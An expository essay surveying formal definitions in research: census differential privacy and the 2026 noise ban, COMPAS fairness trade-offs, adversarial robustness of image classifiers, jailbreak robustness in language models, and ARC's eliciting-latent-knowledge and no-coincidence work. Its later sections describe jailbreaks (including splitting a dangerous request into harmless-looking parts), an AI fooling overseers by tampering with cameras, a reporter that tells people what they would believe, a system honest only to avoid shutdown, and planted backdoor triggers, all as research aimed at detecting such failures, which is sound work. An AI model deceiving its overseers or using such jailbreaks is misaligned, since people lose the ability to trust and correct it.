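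*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) describes how the method, called TopDown, works. The Bureau first adds noise to counts for areas of every size, from states down to census blocks. The data used to draw voting districts divide people into 2,016 categories by voting age, Hispanic origin, race and type of housing. The country had about 11 million blocks in 2010, so most of these categories are empty in most blocks, and noise can make a count of zero negative. The Bureau then adjusts the counts so that none are negative or fractional and the counts for small areas add up to those for larger ones. It publishes each state's total population without noise.

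Some of the results are clearly wrong. PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* mentions blocks with children but no adults, and areas with more occupied homes than people. Swapping had also introduced errors, but it kept every block's total and voting-age populations exact, so people who drew voting districts lost exact counts they were used to having.

The definition of differential privacy doesn't determine the right value of ε. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) describes a scale from perfect privacy at ε = 0 to perfect accuracy at ε = ∞, and leaves the choice to a policy committee. AP's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool* (2021) reports that the decision followed three years of fierce debate, conflicting academic papers and a lawsuit. A test version in April 2021 had an ε of 12.2. After users asked for more accurate figures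 for towns, tribal areas and racial groups, the committee raised it to 19.61 (17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing). It rejected requests for nearly perfect accuracy at block level because that would have left no workable protection.

In Dwork's inequality, an ε of 12.2 permits a factor of about 200,000, and 19.61 permits about 330 million. Guarantees that weak hardly limit what an attacker could learn in the worst case. But the Bureau used a variant of the definition designed for bell-curve noise, so these factors don't apply exactly. The total ε also covers every table at every level of geography, and each count uses only part of it. The actual protection is probably much better than the total ε would imply, but the definition alone no longer guarantees this.

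Fears about accuracy were somewhat exaggerated. In *Census TopDown*, Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022) used reconstructed data for Texas and found that people could still draw districts with nearly equal populations and detect racially polarized voting. Kenny and colleagues found that TopDown and swapping were similarly accurate on the 2010 census. Errors from both methods were generally no larger than those from other problems, such as undercounting, but they could be large relative to the population of small places.

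### The ban on noise

In June 2026 the dispute became whether the Census Bureau may add noise at all, rather than how much. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibits the Bureau from using noise in any statistics it publishes. The Bureau must instead make its data coarser, for example by rounding counts or grouping ages, and may withhold figures as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban includes swapping, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 method. The 2020 data already published will not change.

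Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that a Commerce spokesperson said "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples. Brookings' *What’s the noise?* (2026) gives a better argument from supporters of the order, who find coarser data more transparent and easier to understand. If the Bureau rounds a count to the nearest ten, readers know that the true number is within five of it, whereas with noise they know only the probability that it is within a given range.

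However, rounding doesn't limit how much one person can change the published figure. Suppose an attacker knows that 14 people in a village have some illness and wants to know whether one more person does. The Bureau would round 14 to 10 and 15 to 20, so she learns from the published figure whether that person has it. Few attackers know this much, but an agency that relies on rounding has to guess what they know. Differential privacy gives the same guarantee whatever the attacker knows.

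The Bureau could prevent such attacks by publishing much less. John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening would leave the 2030 redistricting data with too little detail for most mapmakers to use. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026), the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines points out that the trade-off between privacy and usable data remains when a tool is taken away.

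The order has already caused delays. In August the Census Bureau (2026) said it was still determining when it could release the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its main yearly survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, wrote to ask the Secretary of Commerce to resolve the problem. The Bureau plans to release sample data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before that census takes place. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) lists other disputed proposals for 2030, including a question about citizenship.

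The order specifies which methods the Bureau may use, but it doesn't offer another definition of privacy or a way to measure how much privacy a rounded table provides. Critics of the order still use the definition of differential privacy to explain what the Bureau would lose.

### The dispute over COMPAS

US courts sometimes use a computed score to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica argued that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it more often labelled white defendants as lower-risk. Others replied that the scores meant the same thing for both groups, since black and white defendants with similar scores reoffended at similar rates.

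Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, turned these arguments into three conditions:

1. *Calibration.* In each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
2. *Balance for people who don't reoffend.* Their average score is the same in both groups.
3. *Balance for people who reoffend.* Their average score is also the same in both groups.

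COMPAS satisfied the first condition but not the other two. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

The reason is short enough to give here. Let p be the proportion of a group that reoffends, x the average score of those who don't, and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so

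(1 − p)x + py = p,

which we can rearrange as (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who won't reoffend then gets a score of 0, and everyone who will gets a score of 1.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that a similar conflict affects tools that either give a warning or don't. Consider two groups of 100 people, where 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 75% of its warnings are right. It therefore wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend, but only 4 of the 80 in the second.

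| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correct warnings | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong warnings | 10 | 4 |
| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Proportion of them wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

Someone who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get a warning in the first group as in the second, although the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its warnings are equally reliable.

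We can remove this difference, but only by creating another. Suppose the tool also wrongly flags 20% of the harmless people in the second group, while still finding 60% of the reoffenders. It then gives 12 correct warnings and 16 wrong ones in that group, so only 43% are right. A judge who knew this would have good reason to take warnings about people in the second group less seriously. Alternatively, we could lower the rate of wrong flags in the first group to 5% and keep 75% of warnings right. The tool could then give only 10 warnings in that group on average, and would find 15% of the reoffenders instead of 60%.

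This conflict doesn't depend on how the tool works, so a human judge who estimates risks faces it too. Better AI systems can reduce it, because x and 1 − y shrink as predictions improve, but they can't eliminate it unless they predict perfectly.

Reoffending is usually measured by rearrest, and none of the three conditions can detect bias in that measure. If police arrest people in one group more readily for the same behaviour, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often that group commits crimes.

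### One definition or several

After Dwork's impossibility proof, privacy researchers could agree on a weaker definition because the proof had identified a part of Dalenius's goal that they didn't need. They didn't want to prevent a study from finding that smoking causes cancer. People could reasonably ask that their own participation do them little harm, and differential privacy describes this exactly. It also gave researchers many problems to work on, such as finding methods that need less noise for the same ε. People who disagreed about how much privacy is enough could use the same definition with different values of ε.

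Weakening the fairness conditions doesn't work as well. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if all three conditions nearly hold, then either the predictions are nearly perfect or the groups reoffend at nearly the same rate. It is also hard to find a part of the conditions that nobody needs, because they protect different people. Calibration matters to a judge deciding what a score means, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares more about being wrongly flagged as a risk. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately did not recommend one condition over another.

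The best choice may also depend on what a prediction is for. In online advertising, another of their examples, balance means that a woman who wants to see an ad is as likely to be shown it as a man who wants to see it. Another definition, statistical parity, requires the average score to be the same in each group. The law sometimes requires this, but a calibrated risk score cannot satisfy it whenever the groups have different rates.

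Fairness research failed to produce a definition that everyone accepts. Nobody can tell us whether COMPAS is fair without first choosing what "fair" means, and a company can choose whichever definition its product happens to satisfy. But the research did explain why ProPublica and its critics disagreed about whether COMPAS treated the two groups equally. Both were right about the numbers but wanted different kinds of equality, and no better tool could have satisfied both sides as long as the groups reoffended at different rates. I think this finding is worth more than an agreed definition would have been, since agreement would have required one side to drop a reasonable complaint without knowing why. People who disagree about what AI should be aligned to may likewise have aims that no single system can satisfy.

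Differential privacy didn't remove the conflict between values either. A small town needs accurate counts to get its share of public money, but its residents are the easiest to identify. The definition lets the Census Bureau calculate how much privacy it gives up for a given improvement in accuracy, but a committee still had to decide how much of each the town should get.

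## Robustness of image classifiers to small changes

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, such as cats and trucks. The best ones are neural networks, which contain millions of numbers called weights that a training program adjusts using labelled examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make these networks misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. They altered photographs that a network called AlexNet had classified correctly so that it classified every one as an ostrich. The typical change to a colour value was about 0.65% of the full range.

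Random changes of this size have almost no effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. With much smaller changes designed to cause errors, it classified none correctly. Other networks, including some trained on different examples, also misclassified many of the altered pictures.

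### The distance rule

Researchers had to decide which changes a classifier should withstand. Under the natural criterion, that people can't notice the change, someone has to look at every altered picture. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) studied small worst-case changes and trained networks on the altered pictures. A picture close enough to a photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a computer can label it without asking anyone. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

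The rule that most research settled on is as follows. Let x be a picture, written as a list of numbers, and y its correct label. A classifier f is robust at x if

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the list. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. The usual limit is ε = 8/255 of the full range, so an attacker may change every value, but none by more than 8. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures on which it is robust.

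Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this rule into a goal for training:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the network's weights, S is the set of allowed changes, and E is the average over pictures and their labels. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker's problem, the inner maximum, is to find the most harmful allowed change, and the trainer's problem, the outer minimum, is to choose weights for which even that change does little harm. In practice, the training program searches for a harmful change to each picture, adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered picture correctly, and repeats this many times.

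If the loss is close to zero for every allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed. But the search finds only an approximate maximum, so a low loss in training doesn't guarantee that all allowed attacks will fail. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other attacks using the same kind of information about the network would do little better. They compared this limit on attackers to the one in cryptography, where attackers are restricted to polynomial-time computation. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of pictures correctly under their strongest attack. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach".

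### Scores and proofs

At first, researchers chose the attacks they tested their own defences with, and they often overestimated how well the defences worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of networks, all tested with the same four attacks. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the ranking then shows the lower score. The table gives RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

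| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by 15 points from Mądry's network to the best network of 2019, and by another 14 over the next five years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 leader first. Another network from 2024 scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best score is 42.66%.

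These scores are upper bounds, since a better attack might fool a network on more pictures. A certified defence comes with a proof that no allowed change can alter the answer, so no future attack can lower its certified score. One network in the ranking has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. Attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly every picture on which the attacks fail. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, less than half as many as an ordinary network does.

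Defences without proofs also reduce accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. Where figures existed for an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the robust networks were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, depending on the dataset and the distance rule. Papers on defences rarely give this comparison, so a reader who sees an accuracy of 84% can't tell whether the defence lowered it by 2 points or 10.

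### Defences that failed

According to Gilmer and colleagues, further tests had shown by 2018 that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. New attacks completely defeated six of nine uncertified defences from one leading conference that year and partly defeated a seventh. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that thirteen more defences from leading conferences failed, even though their inventors had tried to test them against attacks designed for them. Those thirteen were chosen as instructive examples, so we can't infer from them what share of all defences fail. Four proposed defences in RobustBench's ranking have a robust accuracy below 2%.

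The rule makes such mistakes likely. One altered picture is enough to prove that a classifier isn't robust, and anyone can check it. Proving that it is robust requires ruling out every allowed change, which is NP-hard in general. An inventor whose attacks all fail may have a good defence or may have searched badly. But because the rule is exact, other people could show which was true, and the inventor couldn't reply that a successful attack didn't count.

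### Attackers who don't follow the rule

Many papers on defences presented small changes as a security threat. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and couldn't find a compelling example. The most common example in the literature was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it, but the attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Spammers who advertise in images make those images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

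An attacker can even keep submitting unaltered pictures until the classifier makes a mistake, and a defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures makes this easier. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear and what they do. The best ordinary classifiers get 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with 93.68% for the most robust one. If the ordinary classifier is assumed to fail on every attacked picture, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of pictures come from attackers who follow the distance rule.

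Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes many of the numbers by far more than 8. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry's network for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet defeated under the distance rule. Large changes to the background left every digit easy to read but reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

The rule also allows some changes that it should forbid. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the network that now leads the ranking and showed people pictures that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. For example, a blurry picture of a horse may stop looking like a horse when each of the picture's 3,072 values can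 change by up to 8. A classifier that agreed with people on every picture would therefore score about 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks to count only if the altered picture still fits its label. This rule would be closer to what people want, but someone or something would have to judge each picture. The distance rule was attractive because it made such judgments unnecessary.

### A test of understanding

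Gilmer and colleagues criticized claims about security but accepted that people might study small changes for other reasons. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives one such reason. Classifiers that beat people on ordinary pictures can do no better than guessing after changes that wouldn't mislead even an uninformed person, which suggests that they reach their answers very differently from people. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal this difference. On this view, it doesn't matter that a real attacker would knock the sign over instead. If researchers can't make a network ignore changes that are irrelevant to what a picture shows, they don't yet know how to make it recognize a cat for the right reasons.

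Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer an explanation of the failure. They studied the set of all pictures that a network classifies as a given object, such as a cat, with more than 90% confidence. They estimate that photographs of cats vary in roughly 20 independent ways, but the network's set varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible ways and included pictures that look like noise to people. A set that varies in so many ways comes close to almost any picture, so a small change to a picture of a dog is usually enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

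Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets tended to be more robust, but even the most robust were far from the figure for humans. This correlation doesn't show that shrinking the sets would make a network robust. Salvatore and colleagues call the problem a "warmup" for AI alignment, because both require a system to behave as people intend over an enormous range of inputs. They suspect that alignment will be harder.

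Scale alone is unlikely to solve even the warmup problem. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The flaw in the rule prevents anyone from reaching 100%, but it doesn't explain why the best network is still 16 points below people.

### How the rule fares on the six questions

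The distance rule attracted many people and gave them something to build on. By 2018 Gilmer and colleagues had found well over fifty papers that used it. Several networks near the top of RobustBench's ranking are modified versions of others there, and their inventors could measure whether each modification helped. People could also settle disputes about whether a defence worked, at least for defences that failed.

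The formal problem fit the practical one poorly, however, which made the partial results less useful than they look. A code that is 2.5 dB from Shannon's limit already saves power on every transmission, because channel noise isn't chosen to exploit the code's weak points. But if a classifier is robust on 74% of pictures, an attacker who can choose the picture will use one of the other 26%. The best methods also trained networks specifically for the distance rule, and Gilmer and colleagues report that the resulting robustness didn't seem to carry over to other kinds of change.

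Researchers probably settled on the distance rule too early. People who worked on spam and malware had studied real attackers for years, but the work on small changes developed mostly without their involvement. Cryptographers had already included in a definition what Bleichenbacher's attack on web servers later exploited. The distance rule instead came from a surprising fact about neural networks, and its users added the attackers afterwards.

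Critics found the rule's main flaws within a few years, but nobody has found a replacement. When cryptographers learned that virtual black-box obfuscation was impossible, they could turn to a weaker definition that was just as exact. Nobody has an equally exact definition of "changes that leave the content of a picture the same".

### From pictures to language models

Many researchers have since moved from classifiers to language models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the one in classifiers, which is still unsolved. One of its examples is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition, whereas a picture of a cat has a correct label. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the output, and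 some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. People who aren't experts also struggle to judge some outputs, such as whether instructions for a bomb would work.

It is also unclear how to limit attacks on language models. Attacks on a classifier can be limited to small changes to an original input, because the classifier's answer should stay the same under those changes. A language model should never produce certain text, whatever the input, so there is no original to measure distance from. But if every input is allowed, an attacker could succeed by asking the model to repeat a harmful sentence they typed themselves, which would reveal nothing new. Some versions of the problem even let the attacker retrain the model.

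Automated searches find better attacks on image classifiers than people do, but skilled people still outperform them at attacking language models, according to Rando and colleagues. A language model defence that survives automated searches may therefore be far from safe. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so two laboratories may unknowingly test different systems.

The problem of making models forget things has similarly become less well defined. Researchers originally wanted to remove the influence of a single training example, as if the model had never been trained on it, and they found methods that do this exactly. Now they want to remove whole subjects, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, but nobody has defined exactly which knowledge to remove and which to keep.

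Some people see the change as an improvement, because researchers are finally studying real threats, much as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think the models have improved against typical attacks and very little against the worst ones.

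They recommend separating the two purposes. Demonstrating a clearly harmful attack is enough to warn about a real danger, even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly. To understand why defences fail, they prefer narrow formal problems like the distance rule, and argue that people who can't solve those have little hope of solving the broader ones. They mention one candidate, which would let the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length to a request. A model that failed this test would also be vulnerable to attackers without that limit, but passing wouldn't show that it was safe from them.

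## Eliciting latent knowledge and the no-coincidence conjecture

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in Berkeley, started with the threat, unlike the people who settled on the distance rule for image classifiers. ARC's researchers described a way that AI systems might mislead people, and have spent five years looking for a mathematical problem whose solution would prevent it.

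In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a vault with a diamond inside. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that nobody knows how to use them to stop every robber, so an AI system runs it. The system includes a predictor, a neural network that takes a proposed plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another network learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the plan whose video scores best.

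A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera still scores well if the video shows a safe diamond. People could install more cameras, but a more capable system might find plans that make every camera show a safe diamond. Christiano and colleagues wanted to use information the predictor already contains. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a swap, its calculations must somehow represent the swap. They called this latent knowledge and asked how to train the system to report it.

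### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious method is to add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can train it on cases where they know the answer and hope it also answers correctly in harder cases. But at least two very different reporters would do well in this training.

The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. Suppose the predictor records what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then says which of these places it is in. The human simulator uses only the video and the plan, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them.

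| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes |

People can't reliably label cases like the perfect fake, so the training examples have to resemble the other two cases. Both reporters answer all of these examples correctly, so the score doesn't favour the honest one. If people mislabel some examples, the score favours the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes.

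### The builder and the breaker

ARC looked for a better training method by playing a game. A builder proposes a strategy, and a breaker describes a possible case, however unlikely, in which the strategy would produce a bad reporter. The breaker has to argue that the system understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer, and knew better. If the breaker succeeds, the builder needs another strategy.

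Suppose the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people who watch the video, and then label the result truthfully. The operator might exploit one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer could miss this and be penalized in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a very careful viewer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it will miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no person knows.

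The builder could then have AI assistants teach people such facts. But training a network to predict how proteins fold, for example, may take far less computation than understanding why they fold that way. ARC wanted a method that adds little computation to training, so the builder couldn't assume that people would come to understand what the predictor had learned. As a last resort, people might adopt the predictor's model of the world. In the worst case, that model contains nothing they would recognize as a diamond, so they couldn't use it to label anything.

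Christiano and colleagues didn't state each round of this game formally. They compared their informal arguments to a proof that a mathematician leaves informal because she expects she could formalize it. They avoided borderline cases by considering only unambiguous questions about the physical world, such as whether the diamond is in the room. That made most counterexamples easy to agree on, but nobody could say what a proof of success would look like. A strategy succeeded if people tried hard to break it and failed, as with ciphers before cryptography had definitions.

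### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to be the builder. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. A proposal earned a prize if it overcame every counterexample ARC had already listed. A proposal could win without working, and ARC described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries.

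One prizewinning idea was to require the reporter's answers to change gradually. In a hypothetical series of robberies, the robber puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, each time twice as fast as before. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames of video. The human simulator then abruptly changes its answer from "no" to "yes", although the robbery has hardly changed, while the direct translator keeps answering "no". So we could penalize reporters that give different answers when the predictor's internal state is nearly the same. But the predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" would then greatly change what the list describes while barely changing the list itself, so the penalty could be larger for the direct translator.

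Another group of entrants hoped to recognize a human simulator by the model of human thinking it must contain. ARC's counterexample was an obfuscated human simulator, which would pass the test because nobody could find that model in its code. It could still be simpler than the direct translator, so training might produce it first.

ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries but found that most explored approaches its researchers had already considered. It also admitted to making many "fuzzy judgment calls" in awarding the prizes. The contest left a list of counterexamples that people can use to check new ideas. That is more than most failed attempts leave, but a refuted strategy isn't a partial result like the five-colour theorem, which is a weaker version of the four-colour theorem.

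### Why does the diamond appear?

Later in 2022, Christiano described a different approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. We would look for the reason the predictor's videos usually show a diamond, instead of training a reporter. Normally, the reason might be that light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms into the camera. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video looks the same, but this reason no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. A program that could detect the difference would raise an alarm without anyone having to elicit the system's latent knowledge.

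The same test might expose a system that answers honestly during training only because it expects to be shut down otherwise. Its later lies may look as convincing as its honest answers, but a different mechanism will have produced them. Christiano also suggested an easier problem for practice. Researchers train a network to misbehave whenever its input contains a secret trigger, and a detection method has to recognize those inputs when they arrive. Because the researchers planted the trigger, they can easily tell whether a method succeeds.

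All of this requires an exact definition of "reason", which ARC didn't have. Requiring a proof would be too strict, because nobody expects to prove that a simulation of trillions of atoms keeps diamonds in place.

### Heuristic arguments

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to give a formal account of heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving anything about it. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, explains the hope that such an account would let researchers define an anomaly in a network's mechanism mathematically.

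Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, show how these arguments work. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, so if x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x up to a million predicts about 6,250 pairs, but there are 8,169. The assumption of independence was wrong because x + 2 is odd whenever x is, which makes it more likely that both are prime. Correcting for this, and for similar effects of divisibility by 3, 5 and the other primes, raises the estimate to about 8,250.

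A heuristic argument assumes that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. New considerations can therefore overturn it, which can't happen to a correct proof. The 2022 paper proposed cumulant propagation for neural networks, a method that estimates the averages, variances and correlations of the numbers in each layer from those in the layer before. It keeps only the simplest statistics and assumes that the rest don't matter.

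### The conjecture

Such a method is useful only if the behaviour we want to explain has an explanation. ARC's belief that it does comes from Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle. Under this principle, if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find a reason.

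The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into an exact statement about circuits. A circuit is reversible if each of its gates maps different inputs to different outputs, so that we can recover the circuit's input from its output. To make a random reversible circuit that maps 3n bits to 3n bits, we build n² layers. In each layer, we randomly divide the bits into n groups of three and give each group a gate chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits.

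The coincidence, called property P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles inputs at random, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so we expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. For general n, it is about e^(−2ⁿ).

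Some circuits do have the property. One that flips every digit turns the final zeros into ones, for instance, and we have just explained why it works in half a sentence. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some explanation that isn't too long. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that takes a reversible circuit C and a string s, such that:

1. for every C with property P, there is a string s, of length at most polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
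2. for 99% of random reversible circuits, no string makes V accept.

The string is the explanation, and V checks it. V doesn't have to be right about every circuit. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n digits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. It has only 2ⁿ different chances to produce n final zeros, each with probability 1/2ⁿ, so about 37% of such circuits avoid the zeros every time. V has to accept those circuits, though they may have no other structure that explains why they avoid the zeros. It will then also accept similar circuits that do produce the zeros, which the conjecture allows because such circuits are rare.

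ARC tried several versions before this one. In the first, the coincidence was that a circuit with a single output digit gives 1 for every input. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give the same output, so a constant output wouldn't be surprising. V could also ignore the explanation and try a few random inputs. ARC then considered circuits with 2n input digits and n output digits that never output all zeros. Trying random inputs no longer works, because a circuit might output all zeros too rarely for anyone to notice, but random circuits of this kind are still too predictable. Reversible gates solve that problem, as far as anyone knows. ARC's Hilton has said that if a noticeable share of random reversible circuits had property P, then P wouldn't be an outrageous coincidence and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

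Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture, even after a year in which AI systems settled many others. ARC suspects that if it is true, the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Refuting it would be at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP. If every circuit with property P had a short proof of this, V could check the proof, and the conjecture would be true as long as the property is rare. So a refutation would show that some of these circuits have no short proof, which would imply P ≠ NP.

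*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that the conjecture, with a plausible extra assumption, implies much stronger versions of itself. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose replacing random circuits with neural networks that have random weights. The networks' outputs for different inputs need to be nearly independent, because otherwise a pattern across many outputs wouldn't be surprising. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that very wide networks meet this condition exactly when the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a normal distribution. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and meets the condition only if it is shifted downwards. Some of Aaronson's students work closely with ARC,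 and he describes the collaboration in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*.

### From circuits to AI systems

To protect the diamond, ARC would use the no-coincidence principle as follows.

1. A network with random weights almost never produces consistent pictures of a diamond from several cameras. When a trained network does, we treat this as a coincidence that needs a reason.
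2. If the principle holds for neural networks, there is an explanation of this behaviour that a program can check.
3. Another program looks for the explanation while the network is being trained. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that once we have a formal checker, this becomes a search with a goal that is easy to compute.
4. When the network predicts a diamond in a new situation, a test measures how much of the prediction the explanation accounts for.
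5. If the explanation accounts for too little, people investigate before the system carries out its plan.

The conjecture supports only the second step, and only by analogy, since it is about circuits. It doesn't imply that anyone can find the explanation in a reasonable time, and Christiano wrote in 2022 that there was a good chance this would be impossible. Even with an explanation of the network's usual behaviour, we couldn't automatically tell whether a new case is an exception. People also wouldn't be able to read the explanation, because it might be as large as the network itself.

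### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) narrowed its goal again in 2025. *Competing with sampling* starts with a detector that examines an AI system's output and decides whether it would be catastrophic. We want to know how often the system produces catastrophic outputs, so that we can train it until it almost never does. If catastrophes are rare enough, we will never see one by testing random inputs. But if we know from the structure of the system and the detector that a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one in a million chance, we can estimate each chance from about a million tests. Multiplying them gives 1 in 10¹⁸, a probability we could never have measured directly.

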